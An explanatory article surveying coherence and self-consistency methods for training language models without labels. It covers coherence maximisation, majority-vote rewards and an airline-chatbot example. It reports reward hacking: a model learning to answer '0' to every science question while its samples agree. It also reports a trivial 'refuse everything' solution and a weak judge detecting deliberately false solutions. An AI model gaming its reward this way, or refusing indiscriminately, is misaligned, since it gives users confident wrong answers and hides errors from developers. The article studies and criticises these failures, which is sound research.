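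Trivial solutions appeared here too. A model that says it refuses everything, and does, is perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues discouraged this by penalising refusals that the stated rule didn't require and by continuing ordinary instruction training. Models also tended to report that they followed the principle "be safe", which is too vague to predict anything. To prevent this, the researchers prompted the model to state what it would not write, what it would write and under which conditions. They also had the panel's judges follow different ethical theories, so that a vague rule would make the judges disagree.

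The method also needs requests that test both sides of a rule. Qwen3-8B seldom refused anything, so the training had few refusals to help distinguish a precise rule from a vague one. Even a perfect score shows only that the model describes its own conduct accurately. A model that says it always tells people the Earth is flat, and does so, describes itself accurately even though what it tells people is false.

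### Coherence as a substitute for labels

Other researchers use coherence to label statements about the world. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method called internal coherence maximisation, which starts with unlabelled items, such as proposed solutions to maths problems. A version designed for large collections works as follows:

1. The model labels every item, for example as correct or incorrect. A program finds labels that contradict each other and replaces them with the most probable consistent ones.
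2. The program divides the items into groups, keeping logically linked items together.
3. For each group, it trains the model on the labels of all the other groups, has the trained model relabel the group, and resolves any new contradictions.
4. It combines the new labels, trains the model on them and repeats the process from step 2.

The aim is to find a set of labels in which each is easy to predict from the rest. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained this way, with no correct labels supplied, matched models fine-tuned on correct labels.

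Qiu and colleagues offer a theory of how this is possible. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the whole set. They compute that probability by multiplying the probability of the first answer by that of the second given the first, and so on.

In their example, a model predicts which sauces somebody uses on burgers and fries. It gives a 30% probability to mayonnaise on both, and 17.5% to mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. The first pair is more coherent, with a coherence of −1.74 compared with −2.51. But when each food is considered separately, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers, at 35% compared with 30%, and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. Choosing the most likely sauce for each food separately would therefore miss the most coherent pair.

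The information comes from pretraining, where the model learned which answers tend to occur together in human writing. The most coherent set of answers is therefore the one that best fits those patterns. Reversing every label should lower coherence because the reversed labels would fit the patterns badly.

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem concerns a learner that balances accuracy on some labelled examples against a penalty for improbable sets of answers. The learner has to choose a probability distribution to measure how improbable a set is. They prove that, in the worst cases, the distribution closest to the one that produced the data maximises a particular lower bound on accuracy. For language tasks, they argue that a pretrained model is the best available choice.

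As they point out, a method with the best lower bound may not have the best results, and they did not compare coherence with other penalties. The theorem also assumes labelled examples. They conjecture that optimising coherence alone gives equivalent results, and support this with an informal argument.

Qiu and colleagues report three small experiments. In the first, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to advanced maths problems and, when instructed, incorrect but convincing ones. A Qwen model with only 0.6 billion parameters acted as the judge. When it scored the solutions one at a time, it gave the incorrect ones higher probabilities. They then measured how much more probable the judge rated solutions to about five related problems when it scored them together rather than separately. The honest solutions scored higher on this measure.

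A weak model may therefore detect falsehoods in work it cannot follow, because false solutions fit together less well. But GPT-5 invented the errors on request, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the test may not carry over to natural errors or to models trained to deceive. They also claim that making answers jointly plausible across many related questions amounts to being truthful, which the experiment doesn't establish.

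The second experiment improved a small Llama model's answers to school maths problems without changing its parameters. In each round, the model answered some problems again, with its current answers to others included in the prompt. Average accuracy over 100 runs rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds, and on new problems it rose from roughly 30% to 40%. In early trials, some runs collapsed into a narrow set of coherent but poor answers. Qiu and colleagues reduced this collapse by drawing half of the new answers from the original prompt, which kept the process close to its starting point.

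In the third experiment, Qiu and colleagues compared different kinds of judge. They had the judges score the coherence of eight models' answers to open-ended research questions, then compared the scores with the models' ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. As the judges got larger, the match between scores and ratings showed a better trend for judges with only pretraining than for those further trained on human preferences. However, people's preferences are an imperfect stand-in for truth.

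Qiu and colleagues answer the objection that coherence optimisation would settle on a conspiracy theory by arguing that pretraining makes most such theories improbable. This is a good reply for falsehoods that conflict with most of the training text, but not for ones the text often repeats. They accept that it is an open question whether pretraining is enough to single out the right set of beliefs.

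### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

The clearest failures come from rewarding reasoning models for giving their own most common answer. The model answers a question several times, a program treats the majority answer as correct, and reinforcement learning makes that answer more likely. *SeRL* (2025) uses this reward, which requires no answer key, to make a single answer as accurate as a majority vote.

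*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that a reward for consistency drives the probability of the initially most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. This can raise accuracy while entrenching errors. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on each of seven questions. On each of three others, it gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35%. Its average accuracy across the ten is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 35%, or 52.5%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70%, but it always gets the other three wrong.

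The training also makes agreement less informative. Before it, five independent samples would rarely all agree, but when they did, the answer would be right about 95% of the time, assuming the remaining wrong answers seldom match. Afterwards, the samples always agree, and the answer is right 70% of the time. A system that abstains when samples disagree would no longer catch any errors.

*From the Inside Out* (2026) reported a similar pattern when training Qwen2.5-7B on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The share of samples that gave the majority answer rose much faster than it did in training with the correct answers, but accuracy did not improve to match.

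Training can also make a model worse than its original majority vote. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen2.5-3B learned to answer "0" to science questions regardless of their content. On one question about preparing a sugar solution and another about the maximum speed of a wheel, the model's working contained the right results, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k, but its final answer was 0 both times. Because all its samples agreed, it received the full reward.

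The model had learned a trivial consistent solution of the kind Pres and colleagues warn about. The proof about the most likely answer doesn't cover this case, because "0" was presumably not the most common answer to these questions at the start. Training changes parameters that all questions share, so a behavior rewarded on some questions can spread to others.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that consensus gives "no independent guarantee of correctness". It cites a 2025 study by Shafayat and colleagues in which majority-vote training improved results at first, then collapsed as the model learned to exploit its own votes. Newer methods ignore uncertain majorities or intervene when the right answer seems to be disappearing from the samples. According to the survey, these safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the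 model's own answers.

However, wrong majorities do not always ruin training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when a majority vote can replace a check against correct answers, using whole batches of questions instead of single ones. On this account, the result depends on whether the errors in the reward share a component. Unrelated mistakes on different questions may push the parameters in different directions and partly cancel out, while a shared tendency, such as answering "0", pushes the parameters the same way each time. Majority-vote training is therefore most promising where the model's most common answer is usually right and its mistakes are unrelated. A developer needs at least some questions with known answers to check whether either condition holds.

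### The Air Canada claims

Suppose a developer trains an airline chatbot to give the same answer to "Can I apply for a bereavement fare after my trip?" and "My brother says I can apply after my trip. Is he right?" Answering yes to both questions earns the same score as answering no to both. If the chatbot usually says yes to the first question, training on its own answers will teach it to say yes to the second too.

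Majority-vote training could do more harm to the answer about the deadline. Suppose the chatbot has no information about it and answers 30, 60 or 90 days at random, with 90 slightly more common. Before training, a system that compared several answers would detect the disagreement and could abstain. Training would reward the 90-day answer until the chatbot gave it every time. Comparing answers would then no longer distinguish this guess from a fact the chatbot had learned.

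The chatbot would handle late requests better if the developer trained it on the consequences of Air Canada's stored rule, including that a customer who has completed the trip cannot apply. The rule implies nothing about a deadline, so the developer would have to add a statement that the policy doesn't give one. The developer would also have to retrain the chatbot if the airline later changed its policy.
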